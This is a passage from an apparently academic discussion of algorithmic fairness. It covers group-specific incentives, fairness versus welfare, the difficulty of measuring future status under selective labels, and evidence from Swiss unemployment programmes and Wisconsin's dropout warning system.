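The unequal treatment is explicit in the design by Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*. They vary the consequences of a decision, which they call its stakes. In their model, a person's status is whether she complies with some requirement, and each person has her own cost of complying. She complies if

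cost ≤ stakes × (TPR − FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the chances of a favourable decision for people who comply and people who don't.

Suppose an agency pays a bonus to people who, according to its imperfect records, have completed a training programme. The design has two stages.

1. Equalise the error rates. Suppose the agency credits 90% of completers and 10% of non-completers in Group 0, but 75% and 25% in Group 1, where its records are worse. If it decides 37.5% of Group 0's cases by tossing a coin, Group 0's rates also become 75% and 25%. Completing the programme then raises anyone's chance of the bonus by 50 percentage points.
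2. Adjust the stakes until equal shares of both groups complete the programme. Let the cost of completing it average 0 in Group 0 and 1 in Group 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. (People with negative costs would do it anyway.)

| | Group 0 | Group 1, same bonus | Group 1, larger bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Expected gain from completing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Share who complete | 84% | 50% | 84% |
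| Share of bonuses that go to completers | 94% | 75% | 94% |

With the larger bonus for Group 1, the agency satisfies both error-rate balance and predictive parity. Penn and Patty prove that, under mild conditions, some pair of stakes always achieves this, however much the groups' costs and records differ. The coin toss also means that the agency makes worse decisions about Group 0 than its records allow. Penn and Patty offer the design as a proof of what is possible and don't recommend it for any particular use. It applies only to behaviour people can still choose, such as paying taxes, and not to a medical diagnosis or a past conviction.

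They then add two criteria about incentives. Equal stakes requires the same decision to have the same consequences in every group. Aligned incentives requires that the system never make compliance less common in any group than it would be without incentives. The larger bonus violates equal stakes but satisfies aligned incentives.

All four criteria can hold together if and only if there is some compliance cost, zero or higher, that the same share of each group falls below. Offering both groups the same bonus can then get everyone whose cost is up to that level to comply. Penn and Patty give three examples, shown here with the bonus our agency would have to pay.

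| Costs in Group 0 | Costs in Group 1 | Compliance without incentives | Common bonus that equalises compliance | Compliance with that bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, spread 1 | Mean 1, spread 1 | 50% and 16% | None | – |
| Mean 0, spread 2 | Mean 1, spread 1 | 50% and 16% | 4 | 84% in both |
| Mean 0, spread 2 | Mean −1, spread 1 | 50% and 84% | −4 | 16% in both |

In the first case, costs are higher throughout Group 1, so offering both groups the same bonus leaves Group 1 behind, whatever the bonus's size. In the second, Group 0 includes many people with very high costs, so a large enough bonus lets Group 1 catch up. In the third, the agency could equalise the groups only by penalising people who complete the programme, which is a severe form of levelling down.

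The second case isn't a rare coincidence, since it still holds when people's costs change slightly. But the agency has to pay the right amount. If both groups were offered a bonus of 2, 69% of Group 0 and 50% of Group 1 would comply. With a bonus of 6, 93% of Group 0 and 98% of Group 1 would comply. An agency that could afford only 2 per person would still have to choose between equal stakes and equal status.

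### Arguments over group-specific treatment

Governments already attach different consequences to the same decision. Penn and Patty mention means-tested benefits and penalties that rise with income. A fixed fine that would ruin a poor driver barely deters a rich one, so scaling fines to income arguably treats the two drivers more equally.

These precedents, however, depend on each person's own circumstances. In the bonus example, about 16% of Group 0 have higher costs than the average member of Group 1, but the agency offers them half as much. The precedents better support a bonus based on income or childcare needs. The agency can't observe people's costs directly, so it uses group membership as a substitute. A bonus based on income would close only the part of the gap that income explains.

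Another argument is that the disadvantaged group deserves a remedy for past wrongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action* traces the philosophical debate to two 1973 articles, Thomas Nagel's on equal treatment and compensatory justice and Judith Jarvis Thomson's on preferential hiring. *Ação afirmativa* (2022), from a University of Lisbon philosophy compendium, separates defences based on past harms from those based on better future results. If the larger bonus is compensation, the agency should pay it even if it changes nobody's behaviour, but supporters have to explain why this agency owes it. Supporters who defend the bonus as a means to equality don't have to prove fault, but their argument fails if the bonus doesn't reduce inequality.

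In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) argue that the usual mathematical corrections are inadequate because algorithms reproduce inequalities built into society. In *The Injustice of Fairness*, Davis and Williams (2026) go further and propose replacing fairness with repair and redress as the basis of algorithmic ethics.

The main objection is that unequal treatment may be unfair to people now. Someone in Group 0 who completes the same programme for half the bonus may have had no part in Group 1's disadvantage. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (Schwöbel and Remmers, 2022) discusses a similar complaint about quotas for women on company boards, which may seem unfair to men with better qualifications. Colleagues may also assume that women who join under a quota are less competent. Schwöbel and Remmers reply that this second worry is based on the assumption that qualified women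 are scarce, although 46% of women aged 30 to 34 in the European Union had completed higher education in 2019, compared with 35% of men. This is weak evidence, because a degree alone doesn't qualify someone for a board. Schwöbel and Remmers also suggest that women on boards may encourage other women to compete for such jobs.

Schwöbel and Remmers defend unequal treatment as a temporary measure that should make itself unnecessary. They don't consider a quota a success if a company has to apply it forever because the pool of qualified candidates never changes. Penn and Patty's design doesn't meet this condition, because they assume the groups' costs stay the same. If the agency went back to a bonus of 2 for everyone, completion in Group 1 would fall back to 50%. In Somerstep and colleagues' model, new workers also keep arriving with the old disadvantage. Someone who accepts unequal treatment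 only for a time needs a reason to expect the disadvantage itself to shrink. For example, the children of people who complete the programme might find training easier.

The disadvantaged group may also have to make more effort. In the hiring example, Group 1 raises its training by 2 and Group 0 by 1. The burden of effort grows with its square, so members of Group 1 bear four times the burden to reach the same productivity, for the same wage. The larger bonus avoids this problem because people complete the programme only if they expect the bonus to be worth the effort.

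But the agency could produce the same behaviour with fines. Suppose it fined people who, according to its records, had not completed the programme, charging 2 in Group 0 and 4 in Group 1. The difference between a favourable and an unfavourable decision would be the same as before, so the same people would comply and the agency would pass the same tests. Yet everyone in Group 1 would be 4 worse off than with the bonus. A quarter of the people in Group 1 who had completed the programme would still be fined by mistake, and would pay twice as much as people fined in Group 0. Penn and Patty leave open whether an institution should use rewards or penalties.

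### Fairness or welfare

Error-rate balance and predictive parity describe only how decisions match status, so they cannot distinguish the bonus from the fine. Kasy proposes asking instead how a decision affects the people who receive it. Under the fairness paradigm he describes, unequal treatment is acceptable if it reflects differences in merit, which usually means a person's value to the decision-maker. The welfare paradigm judges decisions by how well off people end up, usually giving more weight to those who are worse off.

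In one of Kasy's examples, a company uses an algorithm to promote the employees who will add most to its profits. The algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts they will have to care for children or elderly relatives. An economist finds no bias, since the algorithm maximises profit as intended. In the other example, a university sets different cut-offs on predicted grades to admit more minority students, and an auditor calls this discrimination. Someone who looked at welfare might reach the opposite conclusion in both cases, depending on what the promotion or university place would do for each person.

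Kasy measures social welfare by averaging people's welfare after adjusting it so that gains count for less when someone is already well off. Suppose a university has one place left, which would raise one applicant's welfare from 4 to 9 or another's from 0 to 4. The first applicant would gain more, but if we take square roots, her gain is 3 − 2 = 1 and the second applicant's is 2 − 0 = 2. The university should therefore choose the second applicant because she is worse off, whichever group she belongs to.

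Equal welfare can require very unequal treatment. In another of Kasy's examples, a favourable decision adds 1 to a person's welfare and membership of the disadvantaged group subtracts 1. If both groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate, the gap in average welfare remains 1. An institution could eliminate the gap only by favouring everyone in the disadvantaged group and nobody in the other, which few people would accept. But the welfare paradigm doesn't require complete equality, since we can also count the losses to the other group.

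People with the same predicted risk can also differ in how much help would improve their welfare. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) imagines two students who are equally likely to drop out of college. One is struggling academically, while the other plans to leave for a well-funded start-up. A model gives both the same score, but counselling would help the first much more.

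Kasy goes too far in claiming that the conflicts between fairness criteria vanish when profits are maximised. The proof compares an employer's profits with those of an employer who knows everyone's true productivity. Profits can approach that level only if predictions are nearly perfect, which is one of the two exceptions to these conflicts Kleinberg and colleagues had already identified. A bank that makes the most profitable use of imperfect records can still fail both tests.

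### What facts could settle

Schwöbel and Remmers suggest asking three questions about any intervention: whether we share its goal, whether the chosen measure captures that goal, and whether the intervention has the effect its supporters expect. The last question is factual. A trial could show how many people in each group complete the programme at different bonuses, and so whether a common bonus could equalise the groups. Other evidence could show whether quotas damage women's reputations or whether a group's costs fall over time.

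People who agree on all of this may still disagree about whether group membership should affect someone's reward, or how much extra effort an institution may ask of a disadvantaged group. Some disputes involve both empirical and moral questions. If training is a greater burden for Group 1 because its members do more unpaid care work, researchers can measure the extra burden, but whether the agency should make up for it or treat care as a private matter is a moral question.

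The moral question is less pressing, though, if an affordable common bonus would equalise the groups, because people who support group-specific stakes and people who oppose them can both accept it. If costs are higher throughout one group, as in Penn and Patty's first example, people have to choose between equal stakes and equal status unless someone can lower the costs.

Narayanan argues that democratic politics should decide how far an institution must go to correct inequality, because no fairness metric can. In 2016, journalists looked at which neighbourhoods got free same-day delivery from Amazon, and found that the share of Black residents covered was less than half the share of white residents. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. A researcher could define fairness to require almost any degree of correction from Amazon, but the public might not accept it.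 People who agree on the goal may also disagree on the means. In a 2010 European survey that Schwöbel and Remmers cite, 77% of respondents wanted more women in management, but only 19% favoured legal quotas.

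## Can future status be known?

If the public wanted lenders and government agencies to work towards equal status, it would still need a way to find out whether they were succeeding. This is much harder than comparing approval rates, so opponents of tracking status can argue that a regulator shouldn't hold a bank to a standard nobody can check.

### People the bank refuses

In the first lending example, a bank that satisfied equal opportunity lent to 70 of 100 applicants in Group 0 and 40 of 100 in Group 1. It learned which of those 110 borrowers could repay, but not which of the other 90 applicants could have.

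| Share able to repay | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (unknown to the bank) | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Approved applicants | 64 of 70 (91%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 11 points |
| Refused applicants (unknown to the bank) | 16 of 30 (53%) | 8 of 60 (13%) | 40 points |
| All applicants, if the bank assumes that half of those it refused could repay | 79% | 62% | 17 points |

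The gap is 11 points in the bank's own records because the bank approved the most reliable-looking people in each group. The bank could use a model to fill in the missing results for refused applicants, as in the last row. Assuming that half of them could repay is nearly right for Group 0 but far too optimistic for Group 1.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, give a formula for the resulting error:

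measured gap = true gap + r₀ε₀ − r₁ε₁,

where r is the share of a group that the bank refuses and ε is how far the model overestimates those people on average. Here r₀ε₀ is −1 point and r₁ε₁ is 22 points, so the measured gap is 40 − 1 − 22 = 17. The bank could shrink it further without any change in who can repay. If it refused the 8 borrowers in Group 1 who can't, the model would count 4 of them as able, and the measured gap would fall to 13.

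Equal opportunity is even harder to check. Among approved applicants, everyone who can repay has a loan, so the approval rate is 100% in both groups however the bank treats them. In a lending simulation, three methods designed to limit unfairness using only data on approved applicants left gaps in equal opportunity of 30 to 41 points, compared with 38 points for a lender that sought only profit.

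Valdrighi and colleagues reduced this gap to 3 points with a lender that sometimes approves applicants it is unsure about and gives extra weight to the results of borrowers who resemble the people it refuses. The lender's money grew from 1,000 units to 1,246, compared with 1,625 for the profit-seeking lender. They also simulated the allocation of places on an exam-preparation course, aiming to equalise the share of each group able to pass the exam. Their method left a gap of 12 points, compared with 15 for the profit-seeking policy. A method with access to every student's result also left a gap of 12 points, so missing data wasn't the only obstacle.

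The method requires that everyone the lender might refuse had some chance of approval earlier. A bank with a strict cut-off would therefore have to lend to some people who will probably default. Liu and colleagues expect such loans to harm the borrowers, so the bank would be risking that harm to gather evidence.

### Retraining on approved applicants

Retraining a bank's model as new results come in may not correct its mistakes, even if nobody responds to the model, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. In lending terms, their example has applicants who would all repay, 10% of whom have a degree. The model adds some weight to an applicant's score for having a degree and subtracts the same weight for lacking one. The weight can't be negative, and with records of all the applicants the bank would set it to zero. But if the weight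 starts even slightly above zero, the bank lends only to graduates, sees them all repay, and raises the weight to the maximum.

Their remedy is to give each refused applicant a range for the chance of repaying, based on the nearest approved applicants. Suppose people with a score of 600 repay 70% of the time, and the chance changes by at most half a percentage point for each point of score. Someone with a score of 580 then has a chance between 60% and 80%. At 460, the range is 0% to 100%, which is uninformative. The bank trains its model on the actual results of approved applicants and on roughly the least favourable value in the range for each refused applicant.

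Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the retrained model then stays within a limited distance of the one that full records would have produced, provided that retraining on full records would have settled on a stable model. The distance shrinks as the ranges get narrower. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants and 400 rounds of retraining, the model performed about as well as one trained on everyone's results.

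These tests measured the model's error and the equality of approvals, but ranges could also show how much a bank knows about the gap in status. In the example above, suppose the bank can establish that refused applicants have a 40–60% chance of being able to repay in Group 0 and a 5–25% chance in Group 1. Then 76–82% of Group 0 and 35–47% of Group 1 can repay, so the gap is between 29 and 47 points. The bank would know that a large gap remained, but it couldn't detect a 5-point improvement.

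Even these ranges depend on knowing how quickly the chance of repaying can change between similar people. A bank can't learn this from approved applicants alone, because the chance might drop sharply just below its cut-off. The bank needs expert knowledge or some loans made at random. When Valdrighi and colleagues estimated this maximum rate from 2,000 random approvals, they got nearly twice the true value. This made the ranges wider than necessary, but the model's error barely rose.

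### How individuals respond

Nobody can observe how the same person fares both with and without a loan. In their work on lookahead counterfactual fairness, Zuo and colleagues assumed a rule for how people respond, but a real lender would have to estimate that rule from people who received different decisions.

Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, estimate future status under programmes that help unemployed people in Switzerland. Their method, double-robust machine learning, combines a model of people's outcomes with a model of who attends each programme. Suppose 1,000 people with similar records each have a 10% chance of attending a computer course, and the first model predicts that 40% would stay unemployed for a year if they attended. Of the 100 who attend, only 30 stay unemployed, 10 fewer than predicted. Each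 attender represents ten people, so this difference counts as 100, and the estimated average for all 1,000 falls from 40% to 30%. This average is right if either model is right.

By this method, vocational training and computer courses each lowered the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points compared with no programme. Job-search programmes, by far the most common kind, raised it by about 3 points. Most of the programmes helped women slightly more than men, so a policy that assumes the same effect for everyone would be wrong about both groups.

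These "individual" estimates are averages for people with the same records. Two such people could respond in opposite ways and still get the same estimate. Researchers also have no agreed way to say how uncertain each estimate is. A randomised trial would give better averages, since chance would decide who attended. It still couldn't show how a particular woman would have responded as a man, which is what lookahead counterfactual fairness requires.

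### Records that stand in for status

Lending studies often use a credit score as a measure of ability to repay. But suppose two people are equally able to repay, and only one gets a loan. If she repays it and her score rises by 75 points, the records show a difference in status that doesn't exist.

A score can also mean different things for different groups. Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System that estimated each student's chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared these estimates with what happened. Among students with an 80% graduation rate, the system gave white students a score of about 0.35 and non-white students about 0.6. A researcher who treated the score as future status would have concluded that the non-white students were much more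 likely to graduate, although both groups were equally likely to.

A researcher can find such errors by comparing the proxy with later outcomes, separately for each group. This is possible for graduation, which schools record for everyone, but for ability to repay, she would again lack outcomes for the people the bank refused.

### The horizon and outside events

Status also depends on when someone measures it. A six-month training course keeps people from taking a job while they attend, so it could look harmful after six months and helpful after two years. Zezulka and Genin counted people as long-term unemployed if they had no job for 12 months after their programme started, although their data covered 36 months from registration.

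Predictions about the distant future take years to check. Wisconsin launched its system in 2012, but students scored in eighth grade don't graduate until more than four years later. By 2021, Perdomo and colleagues could follow only four cohorts through graduation. The state trained new models every year, so by the time anyone knew how a cohort had fared, schools were using different models.

The longer researchers wait to measure people's status, the more other events can affect it. Gohar and colleagues give this as a reason why some researchers study only one round of feedback. For example, a recession could widen the gap between groups even if a bank did everything right, or a new factory could narrow it without the bank doing anything.

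Comparing places over the same period can separate the bank's effect from these events. Suppose the gap in ability to repay falls from 40 points to 33 in towns where the bank adopted a new policy, and from 40 to 35 in similar towns where it didn't. Five points of the fall would have happened anyway, so the policy accounts for two. An outside event is a serious problem only if it affects one set of towns more than the other, which is less likely if the bank chose at random which towns got the policy.

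### Prospective fairness

An agency can do some of this work before it starts to use a model. Under the approach Zezulka and Genin call prospective fairness, the agency must choose a measure of inequality that matters in its field, such as the gap in long-term unemployment between women and men, and estimate how using the model would change it.

The estimate for each group is

P_after(Y | A) = Σ P_before(Y | A, X, D) × P_before(X | A) × P_after(D | A, X).

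The sum runs over every combination of features X and decision D. The first term is how often people with those features had the outcome after that decision, and the second is how common those features are in the group. Both come from existing records. The third is how often the new policy would make that decision, which the agency can work out from its own plans.

For example, suppose 60% of unemployed women and 40% of unemployed men have little work experience. Among inexperienced people, 60% stay unemployed without a course and 45% with one. Among experienced people, the figures are 30% and 25%. The agency now gives course places to 10% of everyone and is considering giving the same number to inexperienced people only. If there are as many women as men, 20% of inexperienced people would get a place.

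| Long-term unemployment | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 46.9% | 41.1% | 5.8 points |
| Places for inexperienced people only | 46.2% | 40.8% | 5.4 points |

The calculation needs five assumptions.

1. The outcome on record for each person is the one that followed from the decision she received.
2. The records include everything that influenced both decisions and outcomes. If caseworkers sent the keenest people on courses without noting it, the courses would look better than they are.
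3. The new policy makes no decision that people with the same features never received before.
4. Each programme works as well for a given kind of person as it did before.
5. The people who become unemployed have the same mix of features as before.

A bank with a strict cut-off would usually violate the third assumption if it wanted to lend to more people, since nobody below the cut-off has ever had a loan. The fifth assumption rules out people changing their features in response to the policy. Zezulka and Genin admit that this assumption isn't strictly true. They hope the error is small because far more people have jobs than are unemployed, so the agency's past clients are a small share of the pool that new clients come from.

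A recession could break the last three assumptions, but they don't think this undermines the method, because they want to estimate the policy's effect with everything else equal, not forecast the economy.

### The Swiss unemployment study

Zezulka and Genin applied the method to records of 64,296 people from the German-speaking cantons of Switzerland who registered as unemployed in 2003. They simulated the policies on half of these people. In this half, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed.

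The simulated agency ranks people by their predicted risk of long-term unemployment and uses the ranking to fill its programmes. One version, modelled on Flanders, starts with the people at highest risk. Another, modelled on a plan in Austria, starts with the middle 40% because the plan's supporters consider helping the others a poor use of money. The agency then gives each person either a random programme or the one estimated to help her most.

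The next table is for the Flemish version with the best programme for each person. Zezulka and Genin compared ordinary risk scores with scores that they had adjusted towards demographic parity or equal opportunity between women and men. (Some gaps differ slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.)

| Places in programmes | Risk scores | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual policy | None | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 points |
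| Same number | Unadjusted | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 points |
| Same number | Demographic parity | 40.8% | 36.8% | 3.9 points |
| Same number | Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 points |
| Five times as many | Unadjusted | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 points |
| Five times as many | Demographic parity | 36.0% | 33.3% | 2.6 points |
| Five times as many | Equal opportunity | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 points |

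Women had higher unadjusted scores on average, so they got more of the places in effective programmes. The adjustments brought women's scores closer to men's, which split those places more evenly and let both sexes improve by similar amounts. The adjustments therefore made the predictions fairer but left jobs less equally distributed.

Zezulka and Genin also conclude that the adjusted scores did less to lower long-term unemployment overall, but their results don't support this. With the original number of places, the overall rate was 38.6% under all three kinds of score. With five times as many places, it was 34.6% for the unadjusted scores and 34.5% for the others. The adjustments moved the benefit from women to men without reducing the total. Someone who opposes unequal treatment might therefore prefer the adjusted scores, even though they leave women's unemployment up to about one percentage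 point higher.

The Austrian version was no more efficient than the Flemish one. With the best programme for each person, both gave the same overall unemployment rates, but the Austrian version's gaps were slightly larger, at 3.4 and 1.2 points. The choice of programme mattered more than the choice of version. When the Flemish version assigned programmes at random, with the original number of places, overall unemployment was 40.0% instead of 38.6%, and the gap was 3.6 points instead of 3.2. *Risk Scores in Algorithmic Decision-Making as Statistical Fatalism* concludes more generally that agencies should stop predicting risk and instead estimate what would happen to a person under each decision the agency could make.

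The differences of less than a point could be due to error, since the simulation doesn't allow for uncertainty in the estimated effects. It probably also overstates the gains from choosing the best programme, because Zezulka and Genin use the same estimates to pick each person's programme and to predict her result. A programme whose effect is overestimated by chance is more likely to be picked, and the predicted result is then too high.

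The larger differences appear only when there are five times as many places, which is when the fourth assumption is least secure. If a course helps people mainly by putting them ahead of other applicants for the same jobs, it will help less when many more people take it. The study is strong evidence that fairer predictions can fail to make status fairer, but weaker evidence of how large the differences are.

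It also shows that an agency can forecast group status when it has good records. The employment service could do this because it knew who had found work, whether or not they had been on a programme. A bank doesn't have such records for the people it refuses.

### What happened in Wisconsin

A forecast still needs checking against what happens to people once a system is in use. Perdomo and colleagues did this in Wisconsin, using records of about 215,000 students. In 2019–20, 94% of the state's white students graduated on time, compared with 75% of its Black students, so the state needed an effective system.

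The warning system labelled a student high-risk if her predicted chance of graduating on time was below about 75.5%, and recommended that schools attend to these students first. Students just above and below that cutoff were almost identical apart from the label, so Perdomo and colleagues could estimate the label's effect by comparing them, a method called regression discontinuity.

Among 1,888 students near the cutoff, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6, so the label may have had no effect. A moderate-risk label, compared with a low-risk one, raised the chance by an estimated 2.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.1).

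The effect on inequality is even less certain. Perdomo and colleagues repeated the analysis for groups such as non-white students and found no clear difference in the effect, but a study of this size could have missed a large one. If the 1,888 students had divided equally into two groups, the benefit would have had to differ between them by about 14 points to be distinguishable from chance, which is most of the 19-point gap between white and Black students.

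The scores could have widened the gap. A white student with a score of 0.35 and a non-white student with a score of 0.6 would both have been labeled high-risk, but a school starting with the lowest scores would have reached the white student first, even though the two were equally likely to drop out. Perdomo and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the system increased inequality.

It is also unclear what help the label led to. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin didn't systematically record what schools did in response to the scores. So if the label had no effect, nobody can tell whether schools ignored it or gave help that didn't work.

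Perdomo and colleagues think the state's main difficulty was finding effective help, not finding the students who needed it. They trained one model on individual and school data and another on school and district data only. Among the 11% of students ranked most at risk, 61% graduated on time in the first model's group and 68% in the second's. Both groups had room to improve, so help that raised each student's chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points would have produced about as many extra graduates in either. This assumes that the help works equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested.

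They also describe two randomised trials of similar warning systems. In the first, half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states adopted one. After a year, slightly fewer students in those schools were often absent, but suspensions and low grades hadn't changed. The second trial followed 41 schools for two years with similar results. Both were too short to tell whether more students would graduate.

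None of these studies compares the two objectives on real people. The Wisconsin study compares students with different labels, and the trials compare schools with and without a warning system. Zezulka and Genin use real people's records but simulate the policies. The other comparisons of constraints on decisions with constraints on outcomes use simulated borrowers.

### A trial of the two objectives

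An agency or lender could run the missing comparison while introducing a new system. Zezulka and Genin recommend designing such systems so that researchers can evaluate them later, for example by making some decisions at random. A trial could have five steps.

1. Choose at random which areas switch first. Some adopt a policy that keeps later predictions or decisions equal between groups, and others adopt one that aims to equalise status. The remaining areas keep the old policy until the end, to show the effect of outside events. Choosing areas instead of individuals also makes it possible to detect whether the people who get help take jobs from their neighbours.
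2. Before the start, publish the measure of status, the date of the final measurement and the size of difference that would matter. Otherwise researchers could pick whichever year favoured their preferred policy.
3. Measure status for everyone who applies, including people who are refused. For a bank, this would mean asking their permission to use evidence such as wages and missed rent. The bank could also approve a few applicants at random just below the cut-off, with loans small enough that a default would do little damage.
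4. Follow a sample of people who never apply, in case one policy discourages a group from applying.
5. Record what each person received, and report each group's status as well as the gap.

The trial would have to be large. If about 40% of each group have good status, researchers would need about 3,000 people from each group under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in the gap between groups under the two policies. They would need more if people in the same area tend to have similar results.

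A public employment service would be an easier place to start than a bank, because it can find out later who has a job without lending anyone money. The full Swiss dataset has about 100,000 people. A trial that split that many people between two policies could at best detect differences as small as about 1.7 points in the gap between women and men. Zezulka and Genin predict that switching from unadjusted to equal-opportunity scores would change the gap by 0.9 points with the original number of places and by 2.1 points with five times as many, so the trial could detect only the larger change.
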